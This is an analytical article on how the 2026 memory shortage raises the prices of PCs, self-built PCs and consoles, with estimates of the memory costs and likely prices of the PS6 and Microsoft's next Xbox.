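In December, IDC forecast 255 million PCs for 2026, about 41 million fewer than in 2025. The first three quarters account for only about 17 million of that drop. Unless IDC has revised those quarters, fourth-quarter shipments must fall by around 25 million from a year earlier, or roughly 30%. In June it had expected a 20% fall. With 30% fewer PCs sold, even a 34.8% higher average price would no longer make up for the lost sales, and the industry's revenue would be lower than a year earlier.

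### PC prices in 2027

IDC expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005, and the average price to rise a further 15.7%. If both forecasts are right, customers will spend about 3% more in total than in 2026 and get 11% fewer PCs.

Adding 15.7% to a price seen in December 2026 would overstate the forecast average for 2027. The forecast compares the 2027 average with the 2026 average, and prices at the end of 2026 were already well above that year's average. If the average PC cost $1,000 throughout 2025, a 34.8% rise would bring the price to $1,348 by the fourth quarter of 2026. If the 2026 average was $1,170, as IDC forecast in June, another 15.7% would make the 2027 average about $1,354, almost the same as the price at the end of 2026.

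The average price for 2026 has probably turned out higher than IDC expected in June. If that average is $1,220, the 2027 average would be about $1,412, or 5% more than the fourth-quarter price. Even if IDC's June figure was right, much of the increase forecast for 2027 has already happened.

Prices of the cheapest PCs could still rise by more than 5%. Brecher reports that IDC expects no attractive offers at Christmas 2027, because makers will have used up the RAM and SSDs they bought at lower prices. A laptop that costs $480 in a 2026 holiday sale may have no equivalent a year later.

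The outlook also varies by country. IDC expects shipments of PCs and tablets in China to fall 12.4% in 2027 and revenue to fall 6.0%, according to 东方财富网's *机构：成本上涨与需求承压并行 预计2027年中国PCD出货量同比下降12.4%* (2026). That implies the average price would rise by only about 7%. Unlike the global figure, the Chinese one includes tablets, which may explain part of the difference between them. Shipments of gaming PCs in China would fall 9.6%, slightly less than the market as a whole.

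IDC expects PC shipments to rise 4.0% in 2028 and prices to fall by a few percent in the second half of that year, but shipments would still be about a fifth below their 2025 level. Hunt reports that IDC doesn't expect PC sales to bounce back even if demand for AI cools. Long-term agreements and AI orders already tie up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to Gangwar, so a slowdown in AI might free little memory at first.

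### Building or upgrading a PC at home

Someone who builds a PC pays retail prices for the memory and can't rely on a supply contract or a warehouse of older chips. The calculation below uses approximate US prices for 32 GB of DDR5 and a 2 TB Samsung 990 PRO, and keeps the cost of everything else at $900 to show the effect of memory and storage alone:

| | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB of DDR5 | $100 | $435 |
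| 2 TB SSD | $178 | $390 |
| All other parts | $900 | $900 |
| Total | $1,178 | $1,725 |
| Share for memory and storage | 24% | 48% |

The same PC costs $547 (46%) more, and memory and storage make up almost half of the total. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a build with a $2,000 graphics card, but the extra $547 could double the cost of an office PC with no graphics card.

Building a PC at home no longer clearly saves money when a 32 GB RAM kit costs nearly as much as a complete laptop with 16 GB. PC makers can sell from older stock or give up some profit, as HP did. A builder's main advantage is being able to reuse parts. Someone who already owns a suitable RAM kit and SSD avoids the whole $825, and could also consider a desktop sold without RAM.

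Graphics cards carry their own memory, so they face the same pressure. TrendForce expected graphics memory prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter of 2026, 蘇 reports. AI chips were driving most of the demand for GDDR7, which the newest cards use, while memory makers were giving priority to server DRAM on production lines that could have made more GDDR7. Cards with GDDR6 offer only limited relief, because memory makers are cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market.

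Graphics card makers, like laptop makers, have a reason to fit less memory when it costs more. A card's retail price also depends on its graphics processor and on how many cards are available, so it is harder to predict from memory costs than the price of a RAM kit.

Older PCs use DDR4, the generation of memory before DDR5. DDR5 doesn't fit DDR4 slots, so switching means buying a new motherboard and RAM, and often a new processor. An owner with a working DDR4 kit can instead fit a faster processor that works with the existing board. This saves the price of a DDR5 kit but limits the choice to older processors.

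Buying new DDR4 for a fresh build makes less sense. Prices of what TrendForce calls "consumer DRAM", mostly older types for products such as televisions and routers, were also still rising in the autumn, though more slowly than before. The large memory makers were cutting production, which left buyers dependent on smaller Taiwanese suppliers. SSD makers were competing for the same chips, because many drives contain a little DRAM.

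Used memory isn't likely to stay cheap either, since sellers can look up what a new kit costs and charge a little less. The shortage helps people with spare parts. Someone who bought 32 GB of DDR5 for $100 in the summer of 2025 and no longer needs it could probably sell it for well over that. Buyers need to check the type as well as the capacity, because the registered DDR5 modules that many servers use don't work in ordinary DDR5 desktops.

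## Why consoles already on sale became dearer

Consoles usually get cheaper as they age. The PlayStation 4 launched at $399 in 2013 and cost $299 three years later. But the PlayStation 5 with a disc drive launched at $499.99 in 2020 and cost $649.99 in December 2026.

### How console makers normally earn money

Sony and Microsoft sell consoles at a loss or for a small profit. They make their money on subscriptions, their own games, and the share they keep of what players spend on other companies' games in their online stores, typically about 30%. As parts get cheaper, they can cut the console's price and attract people who wouldn't pay the launch price but will also buy games.

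Suppose a company loses $50 on each console and keeps $21 from each $70 game. It recovers the loss when the owner buys a third game. If memory then adds $150 to the cost of the parts and the console's price stays the same, the loss grows to $200, and the company doesn't recover it until the owner buys a tenth game.

In its notice of the August 2026 price rise, Xbox (2026) said the shortage was especially hard on consoles because, unlike phones and computers, they typically sell "for less than they cost to make". Lowry (2026) reports that Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses".

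### Memory that a console can't do without

Laptop makers can save money by fitting less memory, but Sony can't do this with the PlayStation 5 because developers have written its games for a machine with 16 GB. It also can't easily switch to another type of memory, because the console's processor works with GDDR6.

At Counterpoint's average DRAM price, 16 GB rose from roughly $54 to $243 in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The $189 increase is well above the $100 that Sony added to the American price in 2026, although Sony may pay much less than the average.

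Storage is easier to change. Microsoft decided to stop selling its 2 TB Xbox when it raised the prices of its other models, adding $100 to the 512 GB models and $150 to the 1 TB models. The two versions of the Xbox Series S have the same amount of RAM, so the extra $50 increase on the 1 TB version presumably reflects its larger storage.

### Price changes in 2025 and 2026

Prices in the table are rounded up to the nearest dollar or euro. The Series S is the 512 GB model, and the Series X and PS5 are the versions with a disc drive unless labelled otherwise.

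| Date | Console | US price | New euro price | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | PS5 Digital Edition | No change | €500 | Inflation and exchange rates |
| May 2025 | Xbox Series S | $300 → $380 | €350 | Market conditions and development costs |
| May 2025 | Xbox Series X | $500 → $600 | €600 | Same |
| August 2025 | PS5 | $500 → $550 | No change | Difficult economic environment |
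| August 2025 | PS5 Pro | $700 → $750 | No change | Same |
| October 2025 | Xbox Series S | $380 → $400 | No change | Changes in the wider economy |
| October 2025 | Xbox Series X | $600 → $650 | No change | Same |
| April 2026 | PS5 | $550 → $650 | €650 | Pressures in the global economy |
| April 2026 | PS5 Pro | $750 → $900 | €900 | Same |
| August 2026 | Xbox Series S | $400 → $500 | – | Memory and storage prices |
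| August 2026 | Xbox Series X | $650 → $800 | – | Same |
| September 2026 | Switch 2 | $450 → $500 | €500 | Market conditions and business outlook |

Microsoft raised prices worldwide in August 2026, but its notice gave the amounts only in dollars. The earlier PlayStation prices come from PC Gamer's *Sony hikes the PS5 price by $100, PS5 Pro by $150*. The October 2025 Xbox prices come from techyes' *Microsoft xbox console price increase us*, and the May 2025 Xbox prices in euros come from techyes' *Microsoft xbox console controller game price increases worldwide*. Neowin's *Microsoft increases the price of Xbox consoles and accessories* gives the reason for the May rise.

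The two figures in VGC's October article on Micron match the companies' own announcements. Microsoft added $100 to $150 to its consoles, and PlayStation (2026) set the PS5 Pro's price at $899.99 from 2 April. However, VGC's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150* understates how much the Series S has risen since launch. It gives the total rise as 50%, but the increase from $300 to $500 is about 67%.

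### Memory, tariffs and exchange rates

Only Microsoft, in its 2026 notice, blamed memory directly. It said console memory and storage prices had risen more than 2.5-fold. By that account, memory and storage explain the latest $150 of the $300 that Microsoft has added to the price of the Series X since launch. Microsoft added the other $150 in 2025, mostly before memory prices rose sharply.

A US tariff directly raises the cost of selling a console in the United States, while more expensive memory raises the cost everywhere. The price rises of August and October 2025 applied only in the United States, so tariffs are a more likely cause than memory. Microsoft's price rise in May 2025 also came amid uncertainty over tariffs, but it covered Europe as well, which a US tariff doesn't directly explain.

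The memory shortage is a more plausible explanation for the PS5 price rise in April 2026. The price went up by 18% in the United States and by 19% in Britain, from £479.99 to £569.99, according to Thurrott's *Sony Announces New PlayStation 5 Price Hikes Effective on April 2*. Sony's notice didn't mention memory, but in June Hideaki Nishino, who runs PlayStation, acknowledged that the company couldn't "absorb all component cost increases", according to GamingBolt's *PlayStation President Says Sony Can’t “Absorb All Component Cost Increases”*.

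Sony's accounts also suggest that tariffs and exchange rates weren't the main pressure by then. In its results for April to June 2026, Sony (2026) listed US tariff refunds as one reason its game division's operating profit rose by 37%, or ¥54.1 billion. Exchange rates contributed ¥19.1 billion of that increase.

The weak yen may have played a larger part in Japan. On 25 May 2026, Nintendo raised the price of the Japanese-language Switch 2 by 20%, from ¥49,980 to ¥59,980, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2, Switch, and Nintendo Switch Online price increases announced* (2026). It left the price of the multi-language model in Japan unchanged. Both versions need the same memory, so memory costs alone can't explain why only one became more expensive.

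Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 on 1 September by 11% in the United States and 6% (€30) in the euro area, according to VGC's *Nintendo confirms Switch 2 price rises, consoles now $500 in the US* (2026). Nintendo's stated reason, "changes in market conditions", could refer to memory costs, exchange rates or both.

### The Steam Machine

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, had to price a new machine during the shortage. Its Steam Machine is a small PC that plugs into a television and works much like a console. When Valve announced it in November 2025, it had not named a price, but it planned to charge about as much as a PC with similar performance would cost and had ruled out selling the machine at a loss.

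In June 2026, Valve said that its "original goal for the price of Steam Machine is no longer viable", as VGC reports. The cheapest version costs $1,049, according to GamesRadar+'s *As Steam Machine and Xbox are latest to fall to the RAMpocalpyse*.

The machine has 16 GB of DDR5 and 8 GB of GDDR6 for graphics. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average, those 24 GB would cost about $365, compared with $81 a year earlier. Subtracting the extra $284 from the price gives about $765, a very rough guide to what Valve might have charged without the shortage. The estimate leaves out the higher cost of storage, and Valve set its price before the third quarter.

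Valve seems to have had little room to negotiate. GamesRadar+ quotes the company as saying of RAM suppliers, "If we say no, then they never talk to us again." Sony is a much more valuable customer because it buys memory for many millions of consoles a year.

Valve could have absorbed some of the cost, since it takes up to 30% of what players spend on Steam. But if it had cut $300 from the price and earned $18 on each $60 game, a buyer would have needed to buy 17 extra games to make up the difference. Many likely buyers already use Steam on another PC and would have bought some games there anyway.

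A subsidy is also riskier on an open PC than on a console. The owner of a Steam Machine can install Windows and buy games from other stores, and a company could buy fifty for its office and never purchase a game. Sony doesn't face this problem because the PS5 runs only software Sony has approved. These differences make Valve's decision easy to understand, even though it left the Steam Machine $399 more expensive than a PS5.

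### Fewer consoles sold

American console sales fell sharply in the first eight months of 2026, with Xbox sales the lowest on record for that period and PlayStation sales the lowest since 2013, according to figures from the research firm Circana in VGC's *US console hardware market at its most precarious position ‘since the 80s’* (2026). Buyers paid an average of $529 for an Xbox, 26% more than a year earlier, and $597 for a PlayStation, 20% more. Together with the falls in unit sales, these prices imply that total spending fell by about 16% on Xbox consoles and 10% on PlayStations.

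The next few months were better, especially for Sony:

| Period | Country | Xbox units, change from a year earlier | PlayStation units, change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–August 2026 | United States | −33% | −25% |
| September 2026 | United States | −27% | +22% |
| October 2026 | United States | +10% | +5% |
| November 2026 | United Kingdom | +101% | +3% |

The September figures come from Radar Digital's *Xbox has worst September in US; PS5 grows 22%* (2026) and the October ones from One Percent Lows' *Xbox Series X/S dollar sales rise 42% in October 2026* (2026). The PS5 game *Marvel's Wolverine* was the best-selling game in America in September. Mat Piscatella of Circana attributed Xbox's October growth to *Grand Theft Auto VI* and *Gears of War: E-Day*, and he expected the growth to be temporary.

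High prices probably discouraged some buyers, and Piscatella called price sensitivity "a real problem". A lack of consoles also held sales down. Matthew Ball, Xbox's chief strategy officer, said in June that demand exceeded supply and that there was a "severe limitation" on how quickly Microsoft could make more. The memory shortage can therefore reduce console sales by raising prices and by limiting production, and the sales figures don't separate the two effects.

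Sony shipped 2.6 million PS5s from July to September 2026, down from 4 million a year earlier, according to Punch Jump's *PS5 No. 2 hardware in Oct. sales* (2026). The 35% drop is compatible with the strong American sales in September because Sony's figure is worldwide and counts consoles shipped to shops rather than sold to customers.

Sony's game division nevertheless made 83% more operating profit in that quarter (Takahashi, 2026, *Sony's game division profits rose 83% in September quarter*). It had sold almost 98 million PS5s since 2020, and their owners kept buying games and subscriptions. For this reason, Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, considered the timing of the shortage "lucky", according to Push Square's *'We Don't Need to Aggressively Sell the Console'* (2026). A console maker with fewer existing customers would find it harder to wait for memory prices to fall.

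Nintendo is in that position with the Switch 2, which launched in June 2025. The company sold 2.67 million units from July to September 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (CriticalPixel, *Switch 2 Sales Drop 41% as Nintendo Holds Forecast*, 2026). *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Theriault, 2026) reports that its operating profit fell by 16% to ¥73.9 billion.

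Higher prices can explain only part of Nintendo's decline. Sales were unusually strong in the same quarter a year earlier, just after the launch. The higher American and European prices also applied only in the last month of the 2026 quarter, and some people may have bought a Switch 2 in August to avoid them. Nintendo kept its sales forecast for the year.

### The 2026 holiday season

*GTA 6 Causes PS5 Consoles to Sell Out in US* (Barker, 2026) reports that many large American retailers had run out of PS5s by 25 November, after *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out in the week before Black Friday. In Britain, the PS5 Pro was also sold out and the Xbox Series X was hard to find, according to *Xbox Series X Stock Is Getting Particularly Hard To Find Right Now* (Gilbert, 2026). The American chain GameStop had already raised its price for a used PS5 Pro to $1,400, about $500 more than Sony's price for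 a new one.

British sales were strong despite these shortages. The PS5 was the best-selling console in November, with Switch 2 sales close behind and up 28% on the previous year, according to My Nintendo News' *UK* (2026). Xbox sales doubled but still came third. American figures for November had not come out by 4 December.

A popular new game can evidently lead many people to buy consoles at the higher prices, at least for a month. The November figures are less useful for judging demand in 2027, because some buyers probably bought sooner than they otherwise would have.

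Discounts mostly offset the recent price rises. On Black Friday, Amazon sold the Switch 2 with *Mario Kart World* for $499, according to Punch Jump's *Amazon holds PS5, Xbox, Nintendo Switch 2 Black Friday Sale* (2026). This was a good offer compared with $499.99 for the console alone, but Fortune (2025) reported the same price for the bundle before the console's launch.

Microsoft has tried to make its consoles easier to afford without lowering list prices. It offers refurbished models for up to $100 less and is arranging interest-free payments over up to a year. A Series X costs about $67 a month when paid off over the full year.

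### Whether prices may rise again

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies had announced another increase. Nintendo has been the most reassuring. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, told investors in November that the company was not considering another increase for the Switch 2 (Glagowski, 2026, *Nintendo president says company is not considering another Switch 2 price increase*). CriticalPixel describes this as a promise for the current year only.

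Sony has left itself more freedom over pricing. It expects to earn about as much on PS5 hardware as in the previous financial year, despite paying more for memory, by adjusting prices and promotions and cutting other costs, according to AlphaSense's *SONY GROUP CORPORATION Earnings*. It could therefore raise the list price or offer fewer discounts. The company has secured enough memory to meet console demand through March 2028 (Barker, 2026, *Sony Has Secured Enough Memory to Meet Console Demand Through March 2028*). This makes a long interruption to PS5 production less likely, but the memory may still be expensive.

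In June, Microsoft predicted that its memory and storage costs would double again by the autumn of 2027, which is the clearest reason to expect another console price rise. TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM add up to a smaller rise of 34–69% between the second quarter of 2026 and the third quarter of 2027. Microsoft's costs could still double, because consoles also need NAND and depend on GDDR6, which is becoming scarcer. If they do, Microsoft will have to raise prices again, lose more on each Xbox or find savings elsewhere.

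## What dearer memory does to the PlayStation 6 and the next Xbox

Sony and Microsoft are both developing new consoles, but neither has announced a price or release date. Microsoft has revealed more about its hardware, while Sony has told investors more about its memory supply.

### What Sony has said

Lin Tao, Sony's chief financial officer, told investors on 5 November 2026 that development of the next PlayStation was "on schedule", according to GamesRadar+'s *PS6 development is "progressing as scheduled," Sony assures*. Sony hasn't published that schedule, so her statement doesn't rule out a launch in 2027, 2028 or later. Tao gave no name or price, and Hiroki Totoki, the chief executive, said earlier in the year that Sony hadn't decided on a release date, as Output Lag's *Sony confirms PS6 is on schedule, will start spending on its development* (2026) reports.

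That headline is misleading about the spending, because Sony was already investing in the console. Its May forecast included more investment in a new platform, and AlphaSense reports that this would weigh more heavily on the second half of the current year. Tao did say there would be investment in the new platform "from next fiscal year onward", and Sony's next fiscal year starts in April 2027.

In October 2025, Mark Cerny, the lead designer of Sony's PS5, and Jack Huynh of the chip company AMD presented new hardware in a video. It is designed for ray tracing (realistic light and reflections), AI-assisted graphics and data compression. Cerny hoped to use it in a console in a few years' time, but he didn't say how much memory that console would have.

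Over 2026, Sony reported that its memory supply reached further and further ahead:

| Statement | Memory covered |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The minimum needed for the 2026 holiday season |
| Reported 1 August 2026 | PS5 production until early 2027 |
| 5 November 2026 | Projected console sales from April 2027 to March 2028 |

The February statement comes from StatementDog's *索尼 (SONY) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Sony's results call, and the August one comes from GamingBolt's *Sony Confirms Enough Memory Reserves for PS5 Until Early 2027*.

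Sony's November statement is weaker than the word "secured" in many headlines suggests. Barker quotes Sony as saying that, after talks with suppliers, it had "aligned on the quantity of memory needed" for its projected sales. The statement doesn't mention price, and Sony didn't say whether its projection includes any PS6 consoles.

### What Microsoft has said

Jason Ronald, who leads work on the next Xbox, described the console, called Project Helix, at the Game Developers Conference on 11 March, according to Microsoft's *GDC 2026* (2026). It will play Xbox and PC games on a custom AMD chip, with far better ray tracing than current consoles. Gematsu's *Project Helix alpha development kits to ship in 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to send early "alpha" versions to game developers from 2027. TechRadar's *Microsoft confirms its next Xbox Project Helix will go out to studios* says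 Ronald gave no launch date.

Asha Sharma, who became head of Xbox in February 2026, has spoken more openly about cost. In *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma Discusses Gaming Hardware Crisis "We're Not Talking About"*, Parreno (2026) quotes her as saying that memory and storage costs would usually have halved by this point in a console's life but had instead risen 2.75-fold. Sharma said the new console would be expensive only "if we do not innovate", according to Lowry (2026) in *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma wants to innovate*.

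A few days later, Sharma said Xbox needed a new business model because it was hard to imagine a mass audience spending "thousands of dollars on a console generation", according to GamingBolt's *XBOX CEO Says New Business Model is Needed*. The analyst Joost van Dreunen said Sharma also expected memory and storage to cost five times as much by the 2027 holidays as in 2024. This fits Microsoft's own account, which says costs have risen 2.5-fold so far and expects them to double again.

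The only price range for Project Helix comes from the press. *Fortune* profiled Sharma on 20 October in *The non-gamer CEO racing to save Microsoft’s Xbox* (Herrera, 2026). According to GamingBolt's *Next Xbox Console Planned for Holiday 2028, “Next-Generation Handheld” Coming in 2027*, the console is currently projected to cost $1,200 to $1,800, and a handheld Xbox is planned for the year before it. Barker writes that Xbox "has said" it plans those dates, but they come from *Fortune*'s reporting and Microsoft hasn't announced them.

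### The leaked memory capacities

Moore's Law Is Dead, a YouTube channel that publishes hardware leaks, has reported that the PS6 will have 30 GB of GDDR7 and the next Xbox up to 48 GB. Neither Sony nor Microsoft has confirmed these figures, which began circulating before memory reached its late-2026 prices, so the companies may have changed their plans.

The figures are at least technically plausible. The same channel says the PS6's processor has a 160-bit connection to its memory. Each GDDR7 chip uses 32 bits, so the console could have five chips, or ten if they share connections in pairs. Ten 3 GB chips make 30 GB. The leaked Xbox has a 192-bit connection, enough for twelve chips in pairs. Twelve 3 GB chips would give 36 GB, and 48 GB would need 4 GB chips.

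A processor with fewer connections to its memory needs faster memory to move the same amount of data. The PS5 moves 14 gigabits a second over each of 256 connections, or 448 gigabytes a second in total. With GDDR7 running at 32 gigabits a second, the PS6 would move 640 gigabytes a second over 160 connections. With GDDR6 at 20 gigabits a second, it would move only 400 gigabytes a second, less than the PS5. Sony therefore couldn't swap in older memory late in development, even if it were cheaper.

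### The supply of graphics memory

Memory makers are gradually withdrawing from GDDR6, as TrendForce described in the autumn, and this affects the next consoles indirectly. Sony and Microsoft usually keep selling the old console for a while after launching a new one, and a cheaper PS5 would be useful if the PS6 is expensive. But to keep making the PS5, Sony would have to keep buying GDDR6 as fewer production lines make it.

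GDDR7 competes with server DRAM for advanced production lines, and AI buyers want it too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card used for AI work, has 96 GB of it, as much as three PS6s would have according to leaked specifications.

A console launch would use little of the industry's memory output. Ten million consoles with 30 GB each would need 300 million GB. Dividing the industry's third-quarter DRAM revenue of $192.6 billion by Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit gives output of about 12.7 billion GB a quarter, or 51 billion a year. The consoles would take about 0.6% of that. Memory makers could easily supply that much if the price justified switching a production line from server memory to GDDR7. The shortage is therefore more likely to make the next consoles expensive than impossible to build.

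### The memory bill for one console

The estimate below shows roughly what memory and storage would cost in a PS6 with the leaked 30 GB of DRAM. It rests on these assumptions:

- DRAM costs $15.20 per gigabyte, which is Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit for the third quarter of 2026. That average covers all types of DRAM, and no published price shows what Sony pays for GDDR7.
- The console has 1 TB of storage. This is an assumption and not a leak.
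- Storage costs $0.20 per gigabyte. Valve charges $300 more for the 2 TB Steam Machine than for the 500 GB model, which works out to $0.20 for each extra gigabyte. A 2 TB Samsung 990 PRO cost about the same per gigabyte in November.
- DRAM and storage prices rise by the same percentage.
- For the PS5 at its launch in 2020, GDDR6 cost $5 per gigabyte and storage $0.10. Ordinary PC memory cost large buyers about $3 per gigabyte at the time, and graphics memory cost more.

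| Console | DRAM | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 at launch (16 GB, 825 GB) | $80 | $83 | $163 |
| PS6 at late-2026 prices (30 GB, 1 TB) | $456 | $200 | $656 |
| PS6 with prices 20% higher | $547 | $240 | $787 |
| PS6 with prices 50% higher | $684 | $300 | $984 |

TrendForce forecasts that DRAM contract prices will be 19% to 51% higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026, which nearly matches the two higher cases. For a 36 GB Xbox with the same storage, the total would be $747 at late-2026 prices, $897 if prices were 20% higher and $1,121 if they were 50% higher.

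At late-2026 prices, the PS6's memory and storage would cost four times as much as the PS5's did in 2020. Higher prices and larger capacities account for about equal shares of the increase. The PS5's original memory and storage would cost $408 at late-2026 prices, $245 more than in 2020. The PS6's larger capacities add another $248.

Sony probably pays much less than these prices. On the same assumptions, the memory and storage in a current 1 TB PS5 would cost $443. That would leave about $200 of its $650 price for the processor, the disc drive, every other part, assembly, shipping and the shop's share. Sony expects its hardware profit to stay level with the previous year, which would hardly be possible if it paid that much for memory and storage.

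If Sony pays half as much, the PS6's memory and storage would cost $328 at late-2026 prices, still twice the $163 that the PS5's cost in 2020. The PS5 launched at $499.99. If everything else stayed the same, including Sony's profit or loss on each console, the PS6 would sell for $665 with memory and storage at $328, or $993 at the full $656.

Both prices are probably too low, because a faster processor made with a newer manufacturing process is likely to cost more than the PS5's did. The calculation still shows that the console's price depends heavily on a contract price that only Sony and its suppliers know, so people who agree about the shortage can disagree about whether the console will cost $1,000.

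### A higher price or a larger loss

The simplest response to expensive memory is to charge more, which means selling fewer consoles. The research firm Ampere Analysis modelled a 2028 launch of both consoles at $1,000 each, Notebookcheck reports. It assumed that both would be traditional consoles offering mainly more power and better graphics. Combined sales over the first five years could be up to 38% lower than those of the PS5 and the Xbox Series X and S, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Launching PS6 and Xbox Helix at $1,000*.

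Ampere's other estimate is a better guide to the effect of price alone than the 38%, which compares the new consoles with the previous generation. Ampere estimated that at the higher price, people would spend $3.4 billion (12%) less on console games and services in 2031 than if both consoles cost $700. That implies spending of about $25 billion instead of $28 billion. The gap is fairly small because many owners of older consoles would keep buying games.

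Selling the PS6 for $700 when it needs to sell for $1,000 would be expensive too. The PS5 sold about 84 million units in its first five years. If the PS6 sold 38% fewer, Sony would sell about 10 million a year, and giving up $300 on each would cost it $3 billion a year. The lower price would also attract more buyers, which would raise that total. Ampere's $3.4 billion is what customers spend on PlayStation and Xbox together, and the two companies keep only part of it. On these rough figures, a subsidy that large wouldn't pay for itself in 2031, although the extra owners would keep buying games for years.

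A smaller subsidy is more realistic, particularly for Sony. Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026) forecasts an operating profit of ¥700 billion for its game division in the year to March 2027, up from ¥463 billion. Losing $200 on each of 10 million consoles, about as many PS5s as Sony sold in the first eight months, would cost about ¥306 billion at the exchange rate Sony uses for its forecast, or 44% of that profit.

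The division's 83% profit increase in the quarter to September slightly overstates how much more Sony can afford. Half of the increase came about because two costs from a year earlier did not recur: a ¥31.5 billion write-down at the studio Bungie and an ¥18.3 billion accounting correction. Excluding those costs, profit rose by about 29%.

Microsoft is far richer but has less reason to spend money on consoles. Herrera describes Xbox as a $21 billion business with poor finances and a much smaller market share than at its peak. Industry observers wonder whether Microsoft might sell it.

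Microsoft would also find it harder to recover a subsidy on Project Helix, because the console will play PC games. If owners can buy those games from Steam or another rival store, Microsoft won't receive its usual share of those sales. Valve faces a similar problem with the Steam Machine.

### Fitting less memory

At late-2026 prices, cutting the PS6's memory from 30 GB to 20 GB would save $152 per console. Sony could do this by replacing ten 3 GB chips with ten 2 GB ones, using the same ten connections. An amount in between would be harder. Sony could mix chip sizes, as Microsoft did in the Xbox Series X, but 6 GB of that console's 16 GB runs more slowly than the rest.

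Sony has to settle most of this long before launch. The processor contains the circuits that control the memory, so engineers must choose the memory type and the width of the connection before they finish the chip. They then design the circuit board, power supply and cooling around it. A large game can take five years to make, and its developers need a rough figure for usable memory well before they receive final hardware.

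A console's memory capacity can change later than the rest of its design. In February 2013, nine months before the PS4's launch, Sony announced that the console would have 8 GB, though many developers had expected 4 GB. Larger chips that fitted the existing connections had become available. But removing memory that late would force studios to cut back games that were already using it.

Games can't use all of a console's memory, because the operating system reserves some. On the PS5, games can use about 12.5 GB of the 16 GB. If the PS6 reserved 4 GB for its system, a 30 GB model would leave 26 GB for games, about twice as much as the PS5. A 20 GB model would leave 16 GB, only 28% more than the PS5.

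The smaller amount of memory would limit features that many people expect from a new console. Ray tracing needs a detailed map of the surrounding scene in memory, and AI-assisted graphics need room for the AI model and its data. A developer who ran short of memory could use blurrier textures (the images that cover surfaces), show fewer different objects at once, or load data from the SSD more often.

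Microsoft's Xbox Series S has 10 GB of memory, noticeably less than the Series X, and Microsoft normally requires games to run on both. In 2023, *Baldur's Gate 3* reached Xbox months after the PS5 because its developer, Larian, couldn't get split-screen play working on the Series S. Microsoft eventually let Larian leave the feature out of that version. A cheap PS6 with 20 GB and an expensive one with 30 GB could create the same difficulty, since most developers would have to plan around the cheaper model.

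Compression may let consoles manage with less memory. Project Helix will support Deep Texture Compression, according to TweakTown's *Project Helix will enter alpha testing in 2027, Microsoft says*. Textures take up much of a game's memory, so shrinking them could free several gigabytes if they stay compressed until the graphics processor needs them. Developers would have to build this into their games, and it wouldn't reduce the memory other data needs.

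### Fitting less storage

Cutting the storage from 1 TB to 500 GB would save about $100 and cause developers fewer problems. It would mostly inconvenience players. Many big games take up more than 100 GB, so a 500 GB console might hold only three or four.

Sony could let owners add an SSD, as it does with the PS5. That would shift the cost of extra storage to customers and may increase it, since they would pay the retail price for a separate drive. But someone who plays one game at a time wouldn't have to pay for space they don't need. Storage is also easier to change late in development than memory, as long as the built-in drive remains fast enough for the console's games.

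### Waiting for cheaper memory or reserving it early

Sony can wait more easily than most hardware companies, because PS5 owners would keep spending if it postponed the PS6. In August, Totoki said Sony didn't "need to aggressively sell the console", as Push Square reports, and called making money from existing players "quite important".

A delay saves money only if memory gets cheaper. If DRAM and storage cost 50% more at Sony's planned launch date than in late 2026, but only 20% more a year after that date, waiting would cut the estimated bill by $197. TrendForce's main forecast is that DRAM prices will fall from early 2028, which would favour a launch late that year. Micron and Samsung expect the shortage to last throughout 2028, in which case Sony might save nothing by waiting a year.

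If Sony delayed the PS6, it would have to keep paying its development team, and studios might need to rework games they had planned for the launch. The processor would also be a year older when the console went on sale.

Sony could instead reserve memory early under a long contract. A price ceiling like those in Micron's largest agreements would protect Sony from the 50% increase in the example, although Micron hasn't said whether any console maker has one. In return, Sony might have to promise to buy a fixed amount of memory for several years.

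DRAM for 10 million consoles would cost about $4.6 billion at late-2026 prices. If Sony had to provide security worth a fifth of the contract, roughly Micron's overall ratio, it would have to commit more than $900 million before selling a console. Sony would also have less freedom to postpone the launch, and memory it had to pay for in 2028 would be a burden if the PS6 moved to 2029 or sold badly.

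The November agreement on quantities suggests that Sony wants to avoid running out of memory, but it doesn't show how Sony has handled the risk of rising prices. If prices are set each quarter, the agreement would protect production but leave Sony exposed to every price rise.

### The debate over a $1,000 console

Analysts were discussing four-figure consoles by March 2026, when Sony announced that the PS5 Pro would rise to $900, as Pure Xbox's *'$1000 Consoles Will Be The Norm'* (2026) reports. The argument returned in June, when Valve priced the Steam Machine at $1,049. Four analysts gave their views to GamesIndustry.biz, and Video Games Chronicle's *‘North of a grand is the floor’* set them side by side:

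| Analyst | Will the next consoles cost $1,000 or more? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joost van Dreunen, Aldora | Yes, at least that much | Memory makers now care less about consumers |
| Mat Piscatella, Circana | Possibly, "even likely" | Component prices are too chaotic to predict |
| Manu Rosier, Newzoo | Base models probably not, premium ones perhaps | Four digits put buyers off |
| Piers Harding-Rolls, Ampere | Not necessarily | Console makers can offset hardware costs |

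Van Dreunen is the only one of the four who treats $1,000 as certain, and the Steam Machine is weak evidence for his view. Valve needs a profit on each machine and buys far less memory than Sony. It also said its price reflected what it had paid for components over the previous six months. Harding-Rolls makes a similar argument, citing Sony's scale and long relationships with suppliers. He also hopes component prices will be more stable by the time the consoles launch, most likely at the end of 2028 in his view.

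Changes in memory prices since June support van Dreunen's prediction. But Sony's profits have also grown, so it can afford a larger loss on each console than a year earlier. Rosier's prediction is compatible with both changes, because a $999 base model would still avoid four digits. The difference between Rosier's $999 and van Dreunen's $1,000 is trivial for a shopper, but if Harding-Rolls is right, the price could be hundreds of dollars lower.

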